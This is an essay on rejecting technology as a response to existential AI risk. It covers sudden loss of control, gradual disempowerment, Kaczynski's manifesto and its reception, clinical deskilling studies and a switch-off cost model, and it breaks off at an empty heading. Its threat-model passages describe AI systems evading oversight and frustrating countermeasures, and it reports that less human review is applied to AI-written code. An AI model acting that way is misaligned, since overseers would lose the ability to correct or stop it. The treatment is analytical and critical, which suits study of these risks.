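# Refusing Technology as a Response to Existential Risk from AI

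## What does refusing technology mean as a response to AI risk?

Refusing technology as a response to the dangers of artificial intelligence can mean anything from deleting a chatbot to wanting to end industrial society. Its proponents fear that advanced AI could end human control over the future, or human life, and doubt that engineers or governments will make it safe. They agree on little else, including whether to give up one technology or nearly all of it, and a very few have been willing to kill.

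They fear an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes such risks as those that "threaten the entire future of humanity", and the web version of the paper, *Existential Risk*, specifies that this includes the lasting destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction. A world in which people live on, perhaps in comfort, but can never again steer their own affairs would therefore count.

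The worry centers on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, which a few companies build with very large computing resources. California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and later modifications, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law also singles out developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains.

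### Two routes to catastrophe

On the sudden route, a capable system slips out of control and people cannot get it back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for this: the system must be able to evade oversight, carry out long plans and frustrate countermeasures; it must tend to do so; and people must have deployed it with the access to do harm. The tendency does not require malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Experts disagree widely about the danger. Some find extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. The *Safety Report*, using evidence up to December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the necessary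 capabilities. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) described control-undermining behavior as a major practical challenge for safety testing. A review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), supports continued monitoring but warns that overestimating the risk could draw regulators away from harms they can already measure.

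On the slow route to catastrophe, people lose influence gradually, without an AI escaping or any single disastrous event. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages and pay taxes; in the United States, pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to heed what people want. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes from accumulating ones, in which smaller harms build up past a critical threshold. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios,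 points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, which refusal would try to interrupt.

The difference matters for anyone deciding what to refuse. A single developer could set off a sudden loss of control regardless of what the public does. The slow handover depends on millions of people and firms continuing to pass work and decisions to machines, so their reluctance could in principle affect the outcome. The slow handover is also closer to the argument of Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber.

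### Five kinds of refusal

Abstention means not using a technology while remaining in the society that uses it, as when someone refuses to use AI but keeps their phone, job and bank account. Some people abstain more as an experiment than on principle. *Exit (digital) humanity* (Lucci and Osti, 2024) describes the "methodological Luddism" of the political theorist Langdon Winner, who suggested that people stop relying on a technology for a time to learn what it does to them. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes a similar experiment in Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago, Chile, where residents stood in for a chatbot for 12 hours and answered 25,000 prompts.

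Withdrawal means leaving technological society, alone or as a community, to live with little of its technology. The Amish are the usual example, though an imperfect one. Magnus-Johnston's *To Race or to Rein* describes communities that judge each tool by its likely effect on family life and mutual aid. Some refuse the car because it scatters people who depend on living close together, yet keep a telephone in a shed at the end of the lane. They aim to protect their way of life rather than to stop anyone else's machines.

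Obstruction means stopping or delaying the building of a technology, and it includes morally very different acts. It can be lawful, as when someone sues a county for approving a data center, disruptive, as when protesters block a road, or destructive, as when English textile workers smashed machines two centuries ago. Much of the lawful resistance that Molnar reports comes from residents, environmental lawyers and unions. Their complaints mostly concern water, air, pay and surveillance, and many of them may have no opinion about human extinction.

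Kaczynski, who murdered three people and injured others in a bombing campaign from 1978 to 1995, wanted to bring down what he called the technological system, meaning modern technology and the organizations that run it, taken as one interdependent whole. On this view, giving up AI alone would be pointless because the system that produced it would remain. Lucci and Osti call his position "radical Luddism" and note that few critics of technology share it.

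Relinquishment is a collective decision not to develop one dangerous technology while keeping others. A person who wants governments to forbid AI systems more capable than humans, but wants to keep vaccines, laptops and perhaps today's chatbots, is asking for relinquishment. It requires much less sacrifice than collapse, but far more agreement than abstention because the decision must also bind people who would not choose it themselves.

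### Who holds these views

Writers often conflate several currents of thought that lead to different conclusions. Deep ecology is an ethic which holds that nonhuman life has worth apart from its use to people. Degrowth is an economic program that calls for rich countries to deliberately shrink production and consumption until they fit within ecological limits. Either can give someone a reason to oppose an energy-intensive industry, but neither settles what to do about AI. Magnus-Johnston, who places himself in the related limits-to-growth camp, uses AI to design business systems and manage databases, which annoys some of his peers. Kaczynski fits neither current well, because he objected to technology itself more than to damage to nature.

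Anarcho-primitivists think humanity went wrong long before the computer or the steam engine. Their best-known advocate, John Zerzan, blames agriculture, which he says brought domestication, the division of labor, war and slavery, and he has doubts even about language. Lucci and Osti trace his correspondence with Kaczynski and show that the two men had less in common than their reputations suggest. Kaczynski thought the primitivists' picture of early human life was largely myth, and Zerzan moved away from Kaczynski's individualism.

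Neo-Luddism is a loose family of views, mostly nonviolent, that oppose or sharply question modern technology. Glendinning (1990), in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*, hoped for societies whose technologies would make room for creativity, spiritual experience and community. She wanted to reject many technologies, including nuclear, chemical and genetic engineering as well as television and computers. Lucci and Osti report that she also had criteria for good technologies: users should understand them, adapt them to different purposes and be able to do without them at any time. The last criterion rules out dependence, where people can't stop using a technology without unacceptable loss. The Second Luddite Congress, held in Ohio in 1996, described the movement as one of "passive resistance", according to an archived encyclopedia entry, *Neo-Luddism*. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites*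 (2025) uses the label in a still milder sense, for people who want a say in how companies deploy AI, and recommends regulation.

AI-safety campaigners typically want limits on the most dangerous systems rather than a refusal of technology as a whole, and many of them work in or near the technology industry. The contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* include people from ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, two organizations that campaign for such limits, alongside staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The document aims for policies that "allow everyone to embrace general-purpose AI safely and with confidence". Contributors to a research agenda may not agree with every line of it, but an opponent of technology would be unlikely to join this one.

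Violence also isn't typical of people who oppose AI outright. The AI Resist List, a public database that researchers and journalists launched in May 2026, includes lawsuits, union organizing, local campaigns, art and technical tools. It isn't a full count of resistance. Its compilers sympathize with the groups they list and, with one exception, sought their consent, so saboteurs are unlikely to appear on it. Still, the list is consistent with Lucci and Osti's finding that neo-Luddite writers consider violence unnecessary and likely to provoke a strong response from the authorities.

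Watson and Glendinning disagree about whether people can refuse technologies one at a time. Watson (1997), in *Against the Megamachine*, argues that technology has become an environment rather than a set of tools that people can pick up or put down. His example is the car, which did more than replace the horse and carriage. It came with assembly lines, highways and a state able to build them, and it changed towns, farmland and habits. If AI is like that, a society that keeps its chip factories, power grid and software industry will go on producing AI, so relinquishing AI alone is unrealistic. Glendinning's criteria assume that people can sort technologies and keep the ones that suit them. Watson's example is good evidence that large technologies are hard to remove once a society has arranged itself around them. It is weaker evidence that people can't refuse a technology before it is built,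 which is the case that matters most for AI more capable than today's.

### What frontier AI needs, and how to test a refusal

A refusal can slow frontier AI only by touching something that developers need. Bengio and colleagues, in the *Safety Report*, list data, specialized labor and large-scale computing, and put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. For judging refusal it helps to divide the needs a little differently:

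- compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and buildings that supply it;
- electricity, strictly a part of compute, but one that utilities and grid operators control;
- money, including the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centers;
- skilled people, who design, train and maintain the systems;
- legal permission, from a county's approval of a building to the absence of a national ban.

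Developers also need data, but their access to it depends partly on copyright and privacy law, so this need overlaps with the need for permission. These needs may change. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al.) reports that developers now use AI to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work, which suggests that a staff walkout could hurt a company less in future than it would have a few years ago.

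An action should be judged by its leverage, which is how much it changes the chance or timing of dangerous AI after others have reacted to it. Leverage depends on whether the action removes one of the inputs, whether someone else replaces that input, and whether the effect lasts until the danger has been dealt with.

The replacement of what one actor gives up or blocks, by another actor or in another place, is displacement. A simple formula captures its importance:

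net effect = gross effect × (1 − share displaced)

Suppose opponents stop a data center that would have supplied 100 units of compute. The gross effect is a reduction of 100 units. If developers find 90 of those units at other sites, the share displaced is 0.9 and the net effect is a reduction of 10 units. If the share is 1, the campaign changes where the compute is located but not how much there is. The share can exceed 1 if developers become alarmed and build more than they lost, in which case the campaign increases the supply of compute.

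Competition is a reason to expect high displacement. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to hand work to AI "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This prediction rests on reasoning about competition, not on measurement, and it should hold less well where the missing input is scarce or where everyone able to supply it refuses. When one customer cancels a subscription, another may make up the revenue. If every country able to make advanced chips agreed to withhold them, nobody else could supply them. For the same act of refusal, the share displaced can therefore be near 1 when one person refuses and near 0 when all the relevant suppliers do.

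The formula leaves out time, so duration has to be considered separately. A delay helps if researchers use it to learn how to make powerful systems safe, or if governments use it to agree on lasting limits. Otherwise the same danger arrives later. How long a partial refusal could hold off the danger depends on how far behind the other developers are. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models on common benchmarks. If only the leading companies stopped, that gap would be a first guess at how long others would take to catch up. They would probably take longer, because they would no longer have a leader to learn from.

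## What did the Unabomber manifesto argue about machines?

Ted Kaczynski, a Harvard-educated mathematician who lived off the grid in Lincoln, Montana, killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. In a 1971 journal entry, he wrote that his motive was "simply personal revenge", but also that he wanted revenge on the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) studied the surviving journals, drafts and letters from Kaczynski's cabin and prison years, and concluded that the personal and political motives were both real. Fleming found little evidence of psychosis or delusions, although Kaczynski sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia.

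In June 1995, Kaczynski sent his 35,000-word manifesto to The New York Times and The Washington Post under the name FC, for "Freedom Club". The philosopher Ole Martin Moen's *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) recounts that he threatened to intensify the killings unless the newspapers printed it, and that the FBI recommended printing it in the hope of identifying him. The Nation's *What We're Still Getting Wrong About the Unabomber* adds that the Post wanted to prevent another bombing and end what was then the FBI's most expensive manhunt. The Post published the text on September 19, 1995, and split the cost with the Times. An editor's note in The Washington Post's *The Unabomber Trial* (1995) describes an eight-page supplement outside the news sections.

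The plan to identify Kaczynski worked. His sister-in-law, Linda Patrik, suspected him, and his brother David compared the manifesto with old letters and went to the FBI. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, and in 1998 he accepted life imprisonment without parole in a plea agreement. He died in a federal prison in June 2023, apparently by suicide, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023).

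### Paragraphs 171 to 179

Kaczynski (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, spends most of his numbered paragraphs on other subjects, including the loss of freedom in large organizations, psychological suffering and a long attack on the political left. He discusses intelligent machines in a short section called "The Future". It begins with something he hopes won't happen: industrial society survives the next several decades and comes to run smoothly. His argument can be set out as follows, with his paragraph numbers in parentheses:

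1. Suppose industrial society survives and works well (171).
2. Computer scientists either succeed in building machines that do everything better than people, or they fail (172, 175).
3. If they succeed, machines do all the work, and either the machines make their own decisions without human oversight or people keep control of them (172).
4. If the machines make the decisions, humanity is at their mercy, and nobody can guess how they will behave (173).
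5. If people keep control, a tiny elite holds it and everyone else becomes superfluous (174).
6. If the scientists fail, machines still take over the simpler tasks, and the system reshapes the remaining workers to be docile and specialized (175).
7. Mixtures of these outcomes are possible, but no plausible outcome is more palatable (176, 177).
8. Whatever happens, technology creates surroundings unlike those in which people evolved, so either artificial engineering or a long and painful natural selection will change people to fit them (178).
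9. Therefore it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system and take the consequences" (179).

The conclusion depends on comparing the futures Kaczynski describes with life after a collapse, which he doesn't do in these paragraphs. Elsewhere he concedes that a breakdown would be very painful, but argues that it should come soon because the damage increases as the system grows. Premise 7 is also weaker than it looks, because he admits that his scenarios don't exhaust the possibilities. He claims only that he can't envision a plausible one he would like better, so a reader who can has no reason to accept the conclusion.

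In the fifth premise, what happens to ordinary people depends on the character of the elite. A ruthless elite might exterminate them. A humane one might use propaganda or other techniques to lower the birth rate until most of humanity died out. A soft-hearted elite might keep everyone healthy and occupied with hobbies, and give "treatment" to anyone who became dissatisfied. Kaczynski objects even to this last outcome because he thinks people need what he calls the power process, which means having goals that take effort, working toward them, and reaching at least some of them. The elite would have to engineer that need out of people or divert it into something harmless. People might then be happy, he writes, but they would have "the status of domestic animals". In Bostrom's terms, this comfortable world could still be an existential catastrophe.

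In these paragraphs, people rather than machines carry out the exterminations. Kaczynski declines to predict what machines would do if they were in charge.

### How people could drift into losing control

Paragraph 173 is the part of the manifesto that most resembles current worries about AI. Kaczynski argues that people might "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that they would have no practical choice but to accept whatever the machines decided. This is his reply to the objection that people would never be foolish enough to hand all power to machines. His argument assumes neither a voluntary handover nor a seizure of power by the machines.

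"Industrial Society and Its Future" argues that people could drift into dependence on machines. As society and its problems become more complex and machines become more intelligent, people let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently, which puts the machines in effective control. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off "would amount to suicide".

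Suppose the operators of a power grid let software balance supply and demand because it prevents blackouts. They add generators and customers that only the software can coordinate fast enough, and the engineers who knew how to do the job by hand retire. No one decided to give up control of the grid, and the software never tried to take it. Kaczynski's scenario extends this process to the decisions that keep a whole society running.

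Kaczynski assumes less about machines than people who fear a sudden loss of control do. His argument requires only that machines work well enough for people to keep relying on them. They don't have to be conscious or hostile, or to evade oversight. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of influence, but they focus more on what happens to institutions that no longer need human labor.

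In paragraphs 127 to 129, Kaczynski explains how people come to depend on a technology, using the car as his example, as Watson does. At first nobody had to own a car, and people who walked lost nothing. Then cities spread out until most residents could no longer walk to work and shops, and the car became compulsory. He thinks this process is hard to resist because each advance looks desirable by itself; he says it would have been absurd to oppose the telephone. Once people and the wider system depend on an innovation, he argues, they can give it up only by replacing it with something more advanced.

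Kaczynski's car example shows how people can come to depend on a machine, but not how intelligent machines could gain effective control. Residents of a spread-out city can't easily stop driving, but they still decide where to go and know when a car has taken them to the wrong place. For machines to be in effective control, people must also be unable to judge the machines' decisions or make those decisions themselves, and this doesn't follow from dependence on a tool.

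### The premise that leads to total rejection

Paragraph 173 describes a danger from one kind of machine, but Kaczynski concludes that people should get rid of all modern technology. He argues in paragraph 121 that they can't remove the bad parts and keep the good ones, because modern technology is a unified system whose parts all depend on one another. Medical progress, for example, depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and advanced treatments need equipment that only a rich and technologically progressive society can provide. In paragraph 200 he warns revolutionaries that if they try to keep some technology, they will end up keeping most of it. A movement that also wanted social justice, for instance, would need fast transport and communications to enforce it, and factories and modern farming to feed and clothe the poor.

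The full argument has two independent premises:

- Danger: if a society keeps handing decisions to ever more capable machines, people will lose control.
- Indivisibility: a society can't refuse those machines while keeping the rest of modern technology.
- Conclusion: people must either give up modern technology or lose control.

The danger premise could be true whether or not hospitals can work without AI. A reader can therefore accept it, reject indivisibility, and conclude that governments should forbid only the dangerous machines. Even a reader who accepts indivisibility can decide that medicine and plentiful food are worth the risk.

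In paragraph 175, Kaczynski argues that life would be bad even without AI. This doesn't fill the gap, because he is imagining a society that tries to build intelligent machines, fails, and goes on automating whatever it can. He doesn't consider a society that could build them and chooses not to, a possibility that only the indivisibility premise excludes.

Kaczynski's medical example gives good reason to expect that a society without computers would lose much of its medicine, but it doesn't show that computer science depends on medicine. People can often give up a technology and keep the ones it depends on. AI depends on electricity, but power stations ran for about a century without AI. To show that AI is inseparable from other technology, Kaczynski would have to show that other technology needs AI. That could become true later, if hospitals, farms and power grids come to rely on it. AI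 would then be inseparable because of the dependence he describes, and it would be easiest to separate before that dependence forms.

In paragraph 208, Kaczynski distinguishes small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from technology that depends on large organizations. When the Roman Empire fell, village craftsmen could still build water wheels, but the aqueducts fell into disrepair. A refrigerator also depends on large organizations, because it needs factory-made parts and a reliable supply of electricity. So his claim that technology is one system applies only to organization-dependent technology, which includes nearly everything invented since the Industrial Revolution.

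He also has arguments against partial refusal that do not depend on the indivisibility premise. He says there are so many different threats to freedom that people who fight them one by one become exhausted, and that reformers tend to relax after a victory while scientists keep working. In paragraph 133 he argues that laws and customs always break down eventually but the technology remains available, so a ban on the genetic engineering of humans would only postpone it. In saying this, he concedes that a society could ban one technology, at least for a while, which the indivisibility premise rules out.

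### Self-propagating systems

In his 2016 book *Anti-Tech Revolution*, written in prison, Kaczynski gave another reason why people wouldn't stop in time. His theory concerns "self-propagating systems", which tend to promote their own survival and growth. A species, a company or a state can be one.

Kaczynski argues that such systems arise in any sufficiently rich environment and then compete. In the short term, natural selection favors those that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences, because a system that holds back for the sake of the future loses ground in the meantime. Slow transport and communication used to limit how far any human group could extend its power. Now that those limits have largely gone, selection tends to concentrate power in a few systems that operate worldwide. He concludes that these systems, if left to compete, will destroy the biosphere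 and all complex life with it. Replacing people with machines wouldn't end the competition, because selection would still produce global systems.

The theory strengthens the argument about drift by adding competition. In 1995 Kaczynski argued that people would hand decisions to machines because the results would be better. But a company that distrusts the machines may also have to use them, or lose business to one that uses them. The theory also gives him a reason to reject giving up only some technologies, even if technology isn't a single system. AI might be easy to separate from medicine, but a country that gave up AI could still fall behind its rivals.

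Competition of this kind is a problem for a country that refuses alone. If all the rivals accept the same limit and can check that the others are keeping to it, none can gain an advantage by secretly breaking it. Kaczynski answers, citing historical cases, that societies can't steer their own development because they are too complex, their factions compete for power, and a wise leader can't reliably ensure wise successors. But competition also takes place under rules, and rules change which behavior is rewarded. A factory that dumps its waste saves money only until a regulator fines it. The theory is more persuasive about states than about factories, since there is no world government to fine a state.

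### Butler, Ellul and the archive

The fear that people could become servants of the machines they rely on is much older than Kaczynski. In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. He suggested, half in jest, that machines were evolving much faster than people and would one day keep humans roughly as humans keep horses and dogs. He called for war to the death against the machines. In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed most of its modern machinery after a scholar warned that machines would come to dominate their makers. The scholar admits that people would die without any machines, so he argues for destroying only those they can spare. He accepts a version of the dependence argument but doesn't go as far as Kaczynski's conclusion.

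Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, suggested in 2023 that Kaczynski may have taken his comparison with domestic animals from Butler. But Fleming doesn't identify Butler as a source, and two writers could easily arrive at that comparison separately.

Kaczynski's debt to Jacques Ellul is much better documented. Ellul, a French sociologist, argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that "technique" had come to govern modern life. He defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of activity. It includes propaganda and management as well as machines, and Kaczynski's idea of the technological system is similarly broad. Kaczynski's brother later said that the book "became Ted's Bible", according to Wikiwand's entry on it. The two men corresponded, but Mosaic notes that Ellul never became an anti-technology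 radical. A 2012 article on The Society Pages, a sociology website, accuses Kaczynski of egregiously misusing Ellul's ideas.

Sean Fleming's 2021 archival study, *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism*, showed that many other apparent influences were coincidences. Kaczynski had not read the technology critic Lewis Mumford or the primitivist John Zerzan when he submitted the manifesto, and there is no evidence that he had read Sigmund Freud or Rachel Carson. Fleming could check this because the University of Michigan holds Kaczynski's papers, including footnotes that he left out of the newspaper version. Besides Ellul, his main sources were works of popular science. The power process combines ideas from the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. Morris argued that animals and people need a struggle to occupy them, and Seligman studied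 learned helplessness, in which those who have had no control over events stop trying to influence them.

These sources help explain why safe AI wouldn't have satisfied Kaczynski. If people need difficult goals of their own, a machine that reliably meets their needs harms them even when it does exactly what they ask. Fleming finds that no simple change in his factual beliefs would have made Kaczynski favor technology. By contrast, most people who worry about losing control of AI would change their minds about a system if someone could show it was safe.

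### Kurzweil, Joy and the charge of reviving Kaczynski

The passage on machines reached the technology industry without the manifesto's conclusion. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines, reprinted paragraphs 172 to 174 under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and named their author only on the next page. The excerpt covers rule by machines and rule by an elite, but omits the premise that the good parts of technology can't be separated from the bad, and the call to get rid of the system.

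Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read the excerpt in a book preprint that Kurzweil gave him in 1998. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he could have been the next target. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but writes that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions when they discovered who had written the passage.

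He consulted his friend Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a supercomputer company. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He was answering Kurzweil's vision of people merging with robots. His answer would not rebut Kaczynski, who expects people to lose control through gradual changes that they get used to.

Joy understood the passage as a case of unintended consequences, and compared it to the overuse of antibiotics, which has produced resistant bacteria. The comparison works insofar as many sensible prescriptions together produce a result nobody wanted. But he himself worried most about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves, and about individuals or small groups who might use them for mass destruction. He proposed relinquishing the most dangerous technologies, which is possible only if they can be separated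 from the rest. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that developing these technologies was inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Other people have used Kaczynski's name to discredit causes he didn't belong to. In 1995 the television host Tony Snow compared the manifesto to a book by Al Gore, as Fleming recounts, and conservative commentators blamed environmentalists for the bombings. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, a group that denies climate change, put Kaczynski's face on billboards in Chicago with the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" It soon withdrew them.

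Pessimists Archive made a similar connection with AI after Kaczynski's death, but argued it more fully. The newsletter says his scenarios closely resemble current concerns about AI, and claims that taking them seriously is dangerous because it encourages prohibition and heavy regulation. It argues that such regulation would make control by a small elite more likely. It also points out that more people had jobs in 2023 than ever before, although Kaczynski had predicted a growing surplus of workers. This is fair evidence against that prediction, but it has little bearing on paragraph 173, since people can keep their jobs while machines make more and more of the important decisions.

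The resemblance is real, but who makes a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. Kaczynski offers reasons that anyone can check without trusting him, and Butler had published part of the idea more than a century earlier. By the same principle, Kaczynski deserves no special credit as a prophet. One reader of the newsletter replied that the "ravings of the deranged" are negligible evidence for or against the dangers of AI. Calling him deranged goes further than Fleming's evidence supports, but Kaczynski had no special knowledge of AI, and later researchers don't confirm his argument merely by sharing his worry. Another reader objected to treating a pause on AI as a halt to all progress, arguing that people could stop developing nuclear weapons, and pause AI until safety research catches up, while still pursuing fusion reactors and printed organs.

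## Would dependence put machines in control?

Kaczynski's argument about drift has four steps. Machines make better decisions than people, so people hand decisions over to them. Human skills and fallbacks then decay, until switching the machines off would do too much harm. By then the machines are in control, even if people still have legal authority over them. The conclusion depends on every step, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

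### Why people hand over decisions

People often delegate to a machine that is no better than they are, because it is good enough and cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing it uses. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to replace. A law firm that expects software to draft its contracts in five years has little reason to hire trainees now. It will then have fewer people who can draft contracts, even if the software turns out to do the job badly.

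In software, delegation seems to have gone furthest at AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counted this itself, and it sells Claude as a programming tool. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim that the share had reached 90 percent. Figures elsewhere are lower. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the share there at about 30 percent in April 2025, also a self-reported figure. It also cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29 percent of the American Python functions it examined on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

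Anthropic tested Claude's ability to decide what to do next separately from its ability to write code. Its staff picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It preferred the choice of the company's best model of November 2025 in 51 percent of cases, and that of a model tested in April 2026 in 64 percent. Because the researcher had gone wrong in every case, these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The company says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

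People at Anthropic still decide what the work is for, but they see less of how it gets done. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs before they enter the codebase. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in a hurry will then be tempted to rely on the automated review alone.

People don't always delegate decisions to machines that perform better. Many would want a human judge to decide who raises a child, even if software had a better record. Such refusals are easiest to sustain where nobody gains by ignoring them. A family court has no competitors, but a trading firm that insists on human judgment may lose money to one that doesn't.

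### Whether skills decay

The best evidence that people get worse at a task after machines have helped them with it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. Because the software ran only on some days, the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after doctors had begun using it.

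Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After it arrived, on days when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. On days when the software was running, the rate was 25.3 percent, which is below the original rate, although that difference could be due to chance.

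The design can't establish that AI caused the fall. The researchers compared two three-month periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against attributing the fall to AI alone.

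It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the fall wasn't an ordinary change over time, because doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months. But that also makes it unlikely that they forgot how to spot a growth. They may have paid less attention instead, which should be easier to reverse than a lost skill. The researchers suspect this too, and Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk attributed the result partly to overreliance.

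A newer trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it, and 27.2 percent afterward. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjusting for which doctor performed each examination, the researchers found almost no difference between that final rate and the starting one.

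The two studies conflict less than they appear to. They used different software and counted different things, and the Norwegian margin of error for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a drop from 28 percent to about 23. Both sets of results are consistent with a real decline of a few percentage points, or with no decline if something other than AI explains the Polish figures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling apart from the Polish study.

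Neither study included doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI from the start, the group that matters most for Kaczynski's argument. A society can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it if the people who have it retire and nobody trains their successors. People can also lose track of work they nominally supervise. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is an anecdote from a company where delegation is unusually advanced, but it describes a problem that a test of individual skill would miss.

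Decay is therefore likely where employers stop paying for practice and training, and avoidable where they keep paying.

### When switching off costs too much

A series of reasonable decisions could trap a country. Suppose it lets an AI system run its freight and payments. Returning to the old methods would cost $10 billion in the first year, and the cost doubles each year as firms close the offices that used to do the work. Keeping the system will cause $400 billion of damage at some point after the seventh year if it is dangerous, and none if it is safe.

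For six years, experts estimate a 10 percent chance that the system is dangerous, so the expected harm of carrying on is 0.1 × $400 billion, or $40 billion. In the seventh year, tests prove it is dangerous.

| Year | Cost of switching off ($ billion) | Expected harm of carrying on ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 160 | 40 |
| 6 | 320 | 40 |
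| 7 | 640 | 400 |

In the first two years the country should switch the system off, even though it is probably safe. From the fourth year, switching it off costs more than the expected harm, so a government that compares the two keeps it running. Proof of the danger raises the expected harm tenfold, but by then switching off costs $640 billion, so the country keeps the system on and suffers a disaster it could have avoided for $10 billion when the danger was only suspected.

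The country could have done even better by keeping the old offices open. Suppose that would cost $1 billion a year and keep the cost of switching off at $10 billion. Over seven years the country would spend $7 billion, with a one-in-ten chance of having to spend another $10 billion, for an expected total of $8 billion. This is cheaper than switching off in the first year, and if the system proves safe, the country still has it.

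The trap depends on the cost of switching off growing faster than knowledge. If the tests had come a year earlier, switching off would have cost $320 billion and been worth it. The cost can also fall, for instance when a rival product makes the old one easier to drop. And people seldom have to choose between all their machines and none, the choice Kaczynski has in mind when he compares switching off to suicide. They can replace one system and keep the others running.

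People who knew that continuing to use the machines would end in extinction should accept almost any hardship to switch them off. Dependence could prevent this only if people were unsure that extinction would follow, or if those who would be harmed by switching the machines off had more say than those who bear the risk.

The doubt could last. Christiano (2019), an AI safety researcher, suggested in *What failure looks like*, a forerunner of the gradual disempowerment argument, that there might be no single moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Most people would be getting richer, and the early signs would resemble familiar problems such as corporate lobbying. Christiano also feared that if people were good at fixing small failures, they might never experience the medium-sized ones that would alarm them.

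### From dependence to control

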